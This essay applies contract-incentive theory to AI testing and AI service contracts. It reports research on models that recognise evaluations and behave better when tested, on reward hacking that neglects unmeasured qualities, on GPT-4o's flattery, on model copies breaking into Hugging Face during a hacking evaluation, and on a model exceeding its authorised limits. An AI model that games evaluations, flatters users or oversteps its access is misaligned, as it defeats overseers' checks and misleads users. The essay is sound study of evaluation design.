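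*AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) describes tests that were gamed deliberately and tests that were gamed without anyone intending it. Some phone makers install software that speeds up the phone during common benchmarks. Hewlett-Packard's printers accepted other companies' ink cartridges during testing and rejected them after an update some months later. People programmed these behaviours, but in two experiments similar behaviour emerged without a programmer writing it. Researchers trained a simulated robotic hand to grasp an object, with people judging its success by eye, and it learned to look as though it was grasping the object. Other researchers, who wanted to keep digital organisms from multiplying too quickly, checked how fast they multiplied during particular episodes. The organisms evolved to multiply slowly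 in those episodes and fast in all the others.

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell that it is being tested. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham and colleagues (2025) asked models to distinguish transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83, meaning it would rate a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one 83% of the time. Guessing would score 0.5, and people scored 0.92.

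Recognising a test matters only if it changes what the model does. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, Schoen and colleagues (2025), from OpenAI and the research group Apollo Research, describe training OpenAI's o3 model not to act covertly, for example by secretly breaking a rule. Covert actions fell from 13% of cases to 0.4%. But the trained model also reasoned more often that it was being tested, and further experiments showed that this reasoning made covert actions less common. So part of the improvement may exist only in tests, just as the air in American counties was cleaner on the days they measured it. In 2025, Anthropic's researchers similarly found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved somewhat more often when they suppressed its internal signs of recognising a test.

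Kovařík and colleagues show how much a model's ability to recognise tests could weaken them. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 50% chance that its coding model is misaligned, meaning here that it would sabotage 1% of its tasks. If the model then completes 1,000 tests without sabotage, the chance that it is misaligned falls to about 1 in 23,000. But this assumes that the model behaves the same way in tests and in use. If a misaligned model would always recognise a test and behave well in it, passing all 1,000 would leave the chance at 50%.

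Current models are somewhere between these extremes, and results depend heavily on how researchers set up the test. Ulurmak and Kurban therefore want researchers to state the exact test conditions with any claim about evaluation awareness. The February 2026 International AI Safety Report did conclude that it had become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use.

In the most serious incident so far, in July 2026, copies of OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during an evaluation of their hacking ability. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, concluded in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that about 700 of some 1,200 copies had taken part, and that they seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the scoring worked. OpenAI had nothing to gain from the break-in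 and published its own report on the failure, so it seems to have been careless with its models rather than gaming the evaluation.

The two kinds of conduct can still overlap. A developer that discovers its model behaves better in tests, and keeps advertising the test score without disclosing this, is responsible for the misleading score even though it never designed the behaviour.

### The multitask model applied to training

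Holmström and Milgrom's model may explain why training produces such behaviour. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) treats the developer as the principal and the AI model as the agent, which does the work and responds to the score it receives in training. This is an analogy, because nobody pays the AI model, and it doesn't directly predict how a developer would respond to money.

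In their set-up, an answer has several qualities, such as accuracy and clarity, and the evaluation covers only some of them. The model divides a fixed budget of effort (in practice, computation) between the qualities. Call the effort on quality *i* *e*ᵢ, and let *g*ᵢ(*e*ᵢ) be how good the answer then is in that respect, with diminishing returns. The model behaves as if it were maximising the sum of *v*ᵢ*g*ᵢ(*e*ᵢ), where

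*v*ᵢ = λ*r*ᵢ + (1 − λ)*w*ᵢ if the evaluation covers the quality

*v*ᵢ = (1 − λ)*w*ᵢ if it doesn't

Here *w*ᵢ is what the quality is worth to the developer, *r*ᵢ is its weight in the evaluation, and λ, between 0 and 1, is the degree to which the model follows the evaluation instead of the developer's real goal. A quality that the evaluation omits loses a share λ of its weight. Wang and Huang prove that the model never gives such a quality more effort than would be ideal, and that the developer always loses some value.

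The proof doesn't show how much. Suppose there are two qualities, each with a value of 1, and the evaluation covers only one, with a weight of 1. The total effort available is 10, and the level of each quality is the square root of the effort spent on it. Ideally, each quality would get 5 units of effort.

| λ | Effort on the measured quality | Effort on the unmeasured quality | Value lost |
|---|---|---|---|
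| 0.1 | 5.5 | 4.5 | 0.1% |
| 0.5 | 8.0 | 2.0 | 5% |
| 0.9 | 9.9 | 0.1 | 23% |

Neglect is inevitable in all three rows, but nobody would notice it in the top one. A developer needs to know λ before it can tell whether it has a problem. Wang and Huang would estimate λ by comparing a model's behaviour with and without an evaluation. Evaluation awareness makes this estimate too low, because a model that treats both conditions as tests will behave the same in both.

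Much of the result comes from assuming a fixed budget, which means that work on one quality always takes effort away from another. But the technician's inspections rose along with his repairs when one job made the other easier, and a model that learns to reason more carefully may likewise become both more accurate and clearer. Wang and Huang accept that this would reduce the neglect but don't expect it to disappear. They also claim only that a model's behaviour is consistent with this objective, not that the model literally has it.

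One of their corollaries states too broadly that a quality the evaluation covers gets too little effort whenever its weight in the evaluation is below its true value. If the measured quality in the table has a weight of 0.9 instead of 1, and λ is 0.5, it gets 7.8 units of effort, still well above the ideal of 5. Whether a quality gets too little effort depends on how its weight compares with the weights of the others.

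Their argument about single scores is also doubtful. They say that an evaluator that gives one overall score, however sophisticated, covers only one quality and so leaves nearly everything uncontrolled. This doesn't follow, because in Baker's model a single measure loses nothing if it points in the same direction as the principal's goal, even if the goal has a thousand parts. A good overall judgement may therefore do better than a long list of separate checks, though getting the direction right is hard.

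Wang and Huang are more persuasive about models that use tools, such as a web browser or a calendar. Each pair of tools can interact, so the number of things that can go wrong grows faster than the number of tools. Suppose one pair in five interacts in a way that matters, and testers check one quality per tool. With 10 tools there are 19 qualities, and the testers cover 53% of them. With 100 tools there are 1,090, and they cover 9%. This counts every quality equally, and many may be trivial, but it suggests that testing won't keep up by itself. Wang and Huang also conjecture, but say they haven't proved, that a sufficiently capable model would start to undermine its evaluation instead of just working around it.

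One of their examples closely resembles a real case. If the people who rate answers can't always distinguish a correct answer from a pleasing one, training will favour flattery. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that agreed with users far too readily, and withdrew it within days. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company explained that it had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The update did well on OpenAI's usual tests, and a trial with a small number of users suggested that they liked it. Some expert testers felt that something was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for flattery and released the update.

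OpenAI chose a poor proxy and was misled by it. Nobody outside the company paid it for those ratings, so it wasn't a contractor exploiting a buyer, but the case suggests how a payment might cause harm indirectly. If a government rewarded developers for a score and they trained their models to raise it, the models could get worse at whatever the score omits, even if the developers didn't want that.

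### Developers that reported bad results

Developers' own tests sometimes produce unfavourable results, which suggests that developers don't routinely game them. In September 2026, *Path to Astra* announced that GPT-6 Astra was OpenAI's first model at the Critical level for cyber abilities, the highest in the company's Preparedness Framework. *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*, from Axios, reported that only a small group of testers would get the model's full abilities. Later that month, OpenAI shelved the public release of its successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. The model hadn't reliably stayed within the limits of what it was authorised to do, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*.

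Both decisions probably cost OpenAI sales, at least in the short run, which makes them better evidence than a promise. OpenAI could have tested Astra less thoroughly to keep it below the threshold, or called the 6.1 results inconclusive to protect the release date.

This is still evidence about one company in an unusual few months. The attack on Hugging Face had become public in July, and by September OpenAI was facing a Senate inquiry. Releasing another model that exceeded its authority could have cost the company far more than a delay, so its financial interest may well have favoured caution. A Critical rating can also serve as advertising, because it shows customers that a model is very capable. These two cases also can't show how often developers report bad results, because outsiders can't count the results that developers hide.

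## Which contract designs reduce gaming and neglect?

A city that suspects its lift firm of skipping inspections or relabelling breakdowns can change how much it pays for the score, how it divides the work, what it checks and when it pays. Every change has drawbacks, and changes that reduce neglect often don't reduce gaming.

### Paying less for the score

A lower bonus gives the firm less reason to neglect inspections or falsify its log. As in Baker's model, it discourages honest repairs just as much as relabelling, but the city can still gain because the cost of wasted effort rises faster than the effort. In the earlier example, lowering the rate from 1 to 0.36 cut repair work by 64% and the cost of relabelling by 87%.

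The American retailer Sears paid mechanics in its car-repair shops a bonus based on the profit from repairs that customers authorised, and mechanics misled customers into authorising unnecessary repairs. *Subjective Performance Measures in Optimal Incentive Contracts* (Baker, Gibbons and Murphy, 1993) reports that Sears abolished the plan in 1992, as California officials were preparing to close its repair shops across the state. The case shows why a company might give up a bonus, but it doesn't measure how much honest work the company loses by doing so.

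A strong bonus may also be hard to undo. After the British health service stopped paying doctors for certain kinds of care, the recorded quality of that care fell well below its earlier trend. It may therefore be safer to start with a weak bonus than to weaken a strong one later.

### Separate jobs and fewer distractions

Holmström and Milgrom point out that an employer can encourage a task either by paying for it or by making competing tasks less attractive. In their model of job design, an employer divides many small tasks between two identical workers. The best division gives one worker all the tasks that are easy to measure and the other all the tasks that are hard to measure. The first worker gets stronger incentives and works harder than the second, who has a lighter load and no well-paid task to be distracted by.

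The model also has no shared tasks. If two workers both earn a bonus for the same result, luck affects both workers' pay, and the employer has to compensate both for the risk.

The city could apply this by paying a repair crew for running hours and a separate inspection crew a salary. But the inspectors would then need another reason to do good work, and the repair crew could still falsify the log. Some work can't be divided. A factory worker on a piece rate can always work faster by taking less care, and no second worker can supply that care. Holmström and Milgrom acknowledge that their model exaggerates an employer's freedom to group tasks.

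An employer that can't separate the tasks can sometimes ban the one that competes with its own work. Suppose an hour of a lift technician's time is worth $100 to the city, and he can also repair private lifts during working hours. Private work for *t* hours earns him 120*t* − 10*t*² dollars, so each extra hour earns less than the last. He does private work until another hour of it would earn less than the city's bonus for an hour on its own lifts. In the model, his total hours depend only on the bonus, so every private hour comes out of the city's time.

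| City's bonus per hour | Hours of private work | Private earnings | Loss to the city | Better rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $40 | 4 | $320 | $400 | Ban it |
| $90 | 1.5 | $157.50 | $150 | Allow it |

His private earnings count in the comparison because a technician who can keep them will accept a lower fixed wage. He limits the private work himself when the bonus is high, but when it is low he does so much that the city should forbid it, even though some would be worthwhile. Holmström and Milgrom conclude that employers should restrict people most when their performance is hardest to measure, which may be why bureaucracies have so many rules.

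The evidence is indirect. Anderson and Schmittlein found that electronics companies tended to employ their own salespeople, instead of using independent representatives, when some of the work was hard to measure. One explanation is that an employer can more easily stop its own staff from selling other companies' products. But Holmström and Milgrom offer a second explanation, that the company, rather than the salesperson, owns the goodwill of satisfied customers when it employs its own sales staff.

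### Judgement alongside a formula

A supervisor often notices things that no formula covers, such as a technician's careful work on brakes or a log that looks too good. Basing pay on the supervisor's judgement can therefore address both neglect and gaming. But a court can't enforce a promise to pay for work that somebody judges to be good, so an employer can say that the work was poor and keep the money.

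Baker and colleagues work out when an employer will keep such a promise. Suppose it has promised a bonus of *b*, and its discount rate is *r*. If it breaks the promise, workers will never again believe in a judged bonus, and it will have to rely on a formula alone. It therefore pays up only if

yearly profit with judgement − yearly profit with the formula alone ≥ *rb*

At a discount rate of 10%, a promise of $50,000 is believable only if judgement is worth at least $5,000 a year to the employer.

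Its value depends on how distorted the formula is. In the model, a worker's effort raises the score by more than its true value on some days and by less on others. Distortion is the variance of the ratio of score gain to true value. The table uses an 8% discount rate and one of the paper's cost assumptions, with good work worth $100 to the employer.

| Distortion of the formula | Formula bonus if used alone | Formula bonus alongside judgement | Judged bonus |
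|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | $67 | $67 | $0 |
| 1 | $50 | $46 | $8 |
| 2 | $33 | $15 | $56 |
| 3 | $25 | $7 | $72 |

When the formula for measuring performance is fairly good, an employer can't credibly promise a bonus based on its own judgement, because it would lose too little by breaking the promise. Improving the formula can therefore eliminate these discretionary bonuses. The effect reverses when the formula is so poor that the employer couldn't profitably hire anyone using it alone. Breaking a promise would then end the relationship, and improving the formula makes the relationship more valuable, so the employer can credibly promise a larger discretionary bonus. In some cases, the two kinds of bonus work together even though neither would work alone.

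Workers at Lincoln Electric, an American maker of welding equipment, earned about half their pay from a piece rate and the rest from a year-end bonus based on a supervisor's rating of their dependability, quality, output, ideas and cooperation. They earned about twice the average for manufacturing and produced more than twice as much as others in the industry. After IBM became less profitable and its staff stopped trusting its promise of lifetime employment, managers began to measure each business by figures such as revenue and profit, as the model predicts when a relationship loses value. But Baker and colleagues chose these cases to illustrate their theory, and Lincoln's high output may be partly due to the company attracting unusually productive people.

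The model fits a government buyer less well. A private employer that withholds a bonus keeps the money, so it is tempted to be too harsh. A defence official doesn't keep the money and has to go on working with the contractor. GAO's audits found that officials were too generous. A government buyer that wants to base bonuses on judgement probably needs evaluators who gain nothing from being lenient, like the rotating teams that inspected Acea's contractors.

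### A minimum on every measure

When a contract adds up several scores, a firm can make up for a bad one with a good one. If the city pays a bonus for an average of 80 across running hours and inspections, a firm that scores 100 on hours can score 60 on inspections and still earn the bonus. Requiring at least 75 on each would prevent this. The city could also base the bonus on the lower of the two scores, so that the firm would earn nothing by improving the higher one.

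This addresses neglect, but only of goals that the city measures in some way. It can also prevent gaming when the easiest way to raise one score lowers another, as with the limit on needless refusals in China's content test.

Minimums make luck more important. If a good firm has a 90% chance of clearing each minimum, and the results are independent, it has an 81% chance of clearing two but only a 35% chance of clearing ten. The buyer can set the minimums lower, but then they rule out less neglect. Each minimum is also a threshold, so a firm just below it is tempted to game the measure. Acea got broad improvement without any minimums, perhaps because a contractor that ignored a whole category would have fallen behind its rivals.

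### When does secrecy help?

A ninth-grade teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, was caught in 1989 giving her geography students answers to questions on a statewide test to improve her performance rating, according to a newspaper report that Holmström and Milgrom cite. She could do this because she knew the questions. A buyer can make gaming harder by keeping the test secret or choosing it at random, but the size of the reward determines whether the buyer should do so.

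Edward Lazear analysed this in his 2006 paper *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test*. Suppose each lift needs ten safety checks a month, each check costs the firm $100, and the city can afford to verify only one. The city pays a bonus if the firm has done that one.

| Bonus | Gain from each check if the test is secret | Checks done if secret | Checks done if announced |
|---|---|---|---|
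| $2,000 | $200 | 10 | 1 |
| $500 | $50 | 0 | 1 |

With the large bonus, secrecy leads the firm to do all ten checks. With the small one, a one-in-ten chance of earning $500 doesn't cover the cost of a check, so the firm does nothing. The city would then do better to announce the most important check, so that the firm does at least that one. Lazear applies the same logic to police who have too few cars to deter speeding everywhere, and to pupils who find learning so hard that they would give up if the test could cover anything.

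Keeping secret which task will be rewarded can also balance a firm's effort between tasks that compete for its time. A technician who finds brakes slightly easier than doors will work only on brakes if both earn the same. If he knows that only one will count, but not which, he may work on both to avoid the risk of earning nothing. *Gaming and Strategic Opacity in Incentive Provision* (Florian Ederer, Richard Holden and Margaret Meyer, 2018) finds that secrecy is more likely to beat an open contract when the buyer badly needs both tasks done, the agent only slightly prefers one of them, the agent dislikes risk and the measures contain little noise. Agents divide their effort this way because they dislike risk, so a large company that cares only about its average profit might do just the easier task.

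That extra risk is also the main cost, since the buyer has to pay the agent to bear it. Most of the field evidence for using surprise comes from cases without it. For example, American counties cut pollution on days when they knew a monitor would be running.

### Holding back pay until the damage shows

Construction buyers often hold back 5 or 10% of the price until they have had time to find defects. The builder then loses money if the work fails, whether he neglected it or faked the records. Lincoln Electric, which paid workers by the piece, similarly made them fix any faults in their work on their own time, even if a customer found the faults.

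The payment held back can be large. Suppose the lift firm saves $10,000 by skipping inspections, which raises the chance of a brake failure within three years from 1% to 5%. The city would have to hold back $250,000 to cancel the firm's expected gain. If the firm pays 6% interest on its debts, waiting three years for that money costs it about $48,000, nearly five times what it would save by skipping inspections. The city can cover most of the firm's cost by paying interest on the money, though a small firm may still be short of cash.

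Deferred pay works best for damage that is fairly common, appears soon and has an obvious cause. It can't do much about disasters as rare as a refinery explosion, because a careless firm will usually collect the money anyway. It also has to cover managers who, like those at Texas City, may have changed jobs before any damage appears.

### Auditors whom the polluter doesn't choose

All these remedies depend on someone reporting the results honestly. In the Indian state of Gujarat, industrial plants hired and paid the private auditors who measured their pollution, and an auditor who reported high pollution could expect to lose the client. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested a different arrangement in a two-year field experiment with the state's pollution regulator.

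They randomly selected about half of 473 plants for the new arrangement, which made several changes at once:

- The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random.
- Auditors received a fixed fee from a central pool, not from the plant.
- Independent engineers repeated a random sample of the auditors' measurements.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit. For particulate matter, they reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit, while the independent measurements showed that 59% did. Under the new system, auditors were about 80% less likely to pass a plant that should have failed. Emissions from the plants under the new system then fell by about 0.2 standard deviations compared with the other plants, mostly because the worst polluters cut back.

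This evidence is unusually good because plants were selected at random for the new system and the researchers measured the pollution themselves. The experiment also shows that honest reports can change what firms do, although a report matters to a plant only if the regulator might act on it. But the experiment can't separate the effects of the changes, so a government that copied only the system's random assignment, without the repeat measurements, might see much less improvement.

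The scheme needed a fund to pay the auditors and a second team to check their work. It also relied on a quantity that two teams could measure and expect to agree on. Smoke from a chimney meets that condition more easily than the safety of an AI model does.

### Contracts for AI services

Some researchers have begun to design performance pay for companies that sell access to AI models. Customers usually pay by the token, a piece of text about as long as a short word. They can't see which model produced the answer, so the provider can raise its profit by secretly using a cheaper one. In *Incentivizing Quality Text Generation via Statistical Contracts*, Saig, Einav and Talgam-Cohen (2024) propose basing payment on an automatic evaluation of each answer instead.

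In the simplest case, an answer either passes or fails. Suppose the good model costs up to 3 cents more per answer than the cheap one, and passes 80% of the time while the cheap one passes 50% of the time. The provider will use the good model if the fee for each pass is at least

extra cost / difference in pass rates = 3 / (0.8 − 0.5) = 10 cents

A good provider earns 8 cents per answer on average. With a better evaluation, which the good model passes 90% of the time and the cheap one 20%, a fee of 4.3 cents per passing answer is enough, and the average payment falls to 3.9 cents. Inaccurate evaluation therefore costs the customer money. The customer doesn't need to know the provider's exact costs, only an upper limit on the difference in cost between the two models. When the evaluation has several grades, the best contract among those that never pay less for a higher grade typically pays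 nothing for a poor answer, a fixed amount for an ordinary one and more for an exceptional one.

It isn't clear how often providers switch models secretly. *Clause for Concern*, by Garbuz, Procaccia and colleagues, says that no such deception had been officially acknowledged, though the quality of a service's answers does fluctuate. In *Teaming Up with AI*, Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen (2026) cite Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, which got worse at complex tasks after the company let the model decide how long to think and set its default effort to medium. They see this as cost-cutting that hurts customers. But Anthropic also meant the changes to make the tool faster, and users can see a default setting, unlike a secret switch of models.

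#### Checking closely only when it's worth it

A good evaluation may require a more expensive model or a human expert. *Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation* (Saig, Garbuz and colleagues, 2026) proposes contracts in which the customer starts with a rough, free check and uses the result to decide whether to pay for a thorough one. For code, the rough check might be whether the program runs.

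In their experiment, as Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen describe it, a provider chose between three models, the best of which was GPT-4o. The rough check was the answer's length. Under the best contract, the customer paid $0.03 for a long answer without further inspection. The customer inspected short answers and paid $0.47 for those that compared well with an answer from another advanced model. The customer did 14% better than under the best simpler contract, which based payment on length alone.

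The provider in this experiment could choose only which model to use. A real provider could also easily game the contract by telling the cheap model to write longer answers and collecting the $0.03 every time.

The theory also covers random inspection, where a problem arises like the one in Mirrlees's scheme of rare, enormous fines. Suppose an inspection costs $1 and reveals which model the provider used, and the good model costs the provider $1 more per answer. The customer could inspect 1% of answers and pay $100 whenever it finds the good model. The provider would then have just enough reason to use the good model, and inspections would cost an average of one cent per answer. Inspecting 0.1% of answers and paying $1,000 would cost the customer even less. The customer can always save more by inspecting less often and paying more each time, so there is no best contract. But a customer that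 owes $1,000 whenever it finds the good model has a strong reason to stop inspecting, so its promise to inspect isn't believable. Saig and her co-authors therefore consider contracts in which the customer can't commit to a rate of inspection, or in which an inspection can only lower the payment.

#### Customers who can leave at any time

Most customers of AI services can stop whenever they like, which can undo a contract designed for a fixed period. *Anytime Contracts for AI Services* (Velasevic, Saig and Mazumdar, 2026) uses data on two Anthropic models. Claude Opus 4.1 solved 61% of a set of programming tasks and Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 50%, but Opus cost about 3.4 times as much to run.

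Suppose an attempt with Sonnet costs $1, and the customer pays for each success but leaves after the first one. The provider earns one fee whichever model it uses. On average, it needs two attempts with Sonnet, which cost $2 in total, or 1.6 with Opus, which cost about $5.50 in total, so it uses Sonnet. If the customer instead pays only for a perfect record and leaves after the first failure, the provider never gets paid and has no reason to spend money on quality.

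Among contracts that give the provider a reason to use the good model no matter when the customer leaves, the one with the smallest maximum payment pays a fixed sum if the record so far is at least as likely to have come from the good model as from the cheap one. For these two models, that means a success rate of about 56% or more. This guarantee is expensive. If the customer leaves after the first success, the provider gets the sum only when the first attempt succeeds, and using Opus raises the chance of that by just 11 percentage points. The sum therefore has to be at least $32 to cover the extra $3.50 that Opus costs.

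An honest provider can also go unpaid through bad luck. A provider using Opus would fail the first task 39% of the time, and a customer who left then would owe it nothing. Velasevic and colleagues therefore describe more lenient versions, which limit this risk but cost the customer more. They also assume the customer has enough bargaining power to set the terms. A customer who can recognise a correct answer for free and doesn't mind waiting might still prefer the cheap model.

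These contracts all pay for the quality of the output, not for safety. A provider paid for each program that passed its tests would have no reason to remove a security hole the tests missed.

### Applying the remedies to safety evaluations

If a government rewarded AI developers for safety, it could keep some of the test questions secret so that developers couldn't train their models on them. Lazear's condition applies here too. If the reward is small compared with the cost of making a model safe in every respect, a developer may not prepare at all for a test that could cover any danger. The government might then do better to announce the dangers it cares about most and hide only the exact questions. But if evaluators reach a model through the developer's servers, the developer can see the questions, so the government needs either new questions for each test or a way to run the model itself.

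Keeping test questions secret doesn't stop a model from recognising that it is being tested. To deal with that, evaluators would have to compare its behaviour in tests and in real use.

The Gujarat experiment suggests that developers shouldn't choose or directly pay their evaluators. They could instead pay into a common fund, which a public body would use to hire evaluators and assign them at random. A second team could then repeat some of the tests. Gujarat's rule of rewarding agreement would not suit these tests, because two good teams can get different results from the same model. If one team finds a dangerous ability that another missed, the ability is real, so the scheme could reward evaluators for finding what others overlook. Random assignment would also be less effective in a field with only a handful of qualified evaluators, many of whom may hope to work for a developer one day.

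Two AI developers have promised closer outside scrutiny. On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay that called for AI developers to embed third-party evaluators within their companies. Anthropic committed to doing this without waiting for others. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would match the commitment, according to *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development*, from the news agency ANI. On 29 September both companies signed a White House accord, along with Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI. The Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* reports that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. It is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court.

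An evaluator inside the company could see what an outsider can't, such as abandoned tests, early versions of a model and how hard the staff tried to bring out its abilities. This would help expose weak testing and selective reporting, which published scores can't reveal. But an evaluator who depends on the company for access, and works beside its staff every day, may become as lenient as the officials who set defence contractors' award fees. The commitments will resemble the Gujarat reform only if someone other than the developer chooses the evaluators, pays them and checks their work, and if the developer can't dismiss them for an unwelcome report.

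A government could also hold back part of any reward until a model had been in use for a year or two, and reduce that part for each confirmed incident. Suppose a careful developer can expect 10 incidents, such as users getting past a safeguard, and a careless one 30. If each incident reduced the payment by $1 million, the careless developer could expect to lose $20 million more. Developers couldn't earn the withheld money through test results alone, and they would have a reason to fix problems that evaluators hadn't thought of.

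The incident count would also be a proxy, and a developer could lower it by not looking for incidents, just as firms can leave injuries out of their logs. The government would need reports from users, independent researchers and insurers. It would also need to adjust for the number of users, since a popular model will have more incidents than an equally safe one that few people use. Two years without an incident would be almost no evidence about the risk of the catastrophes that worry people most, so the government would still have to rely on tests before release.
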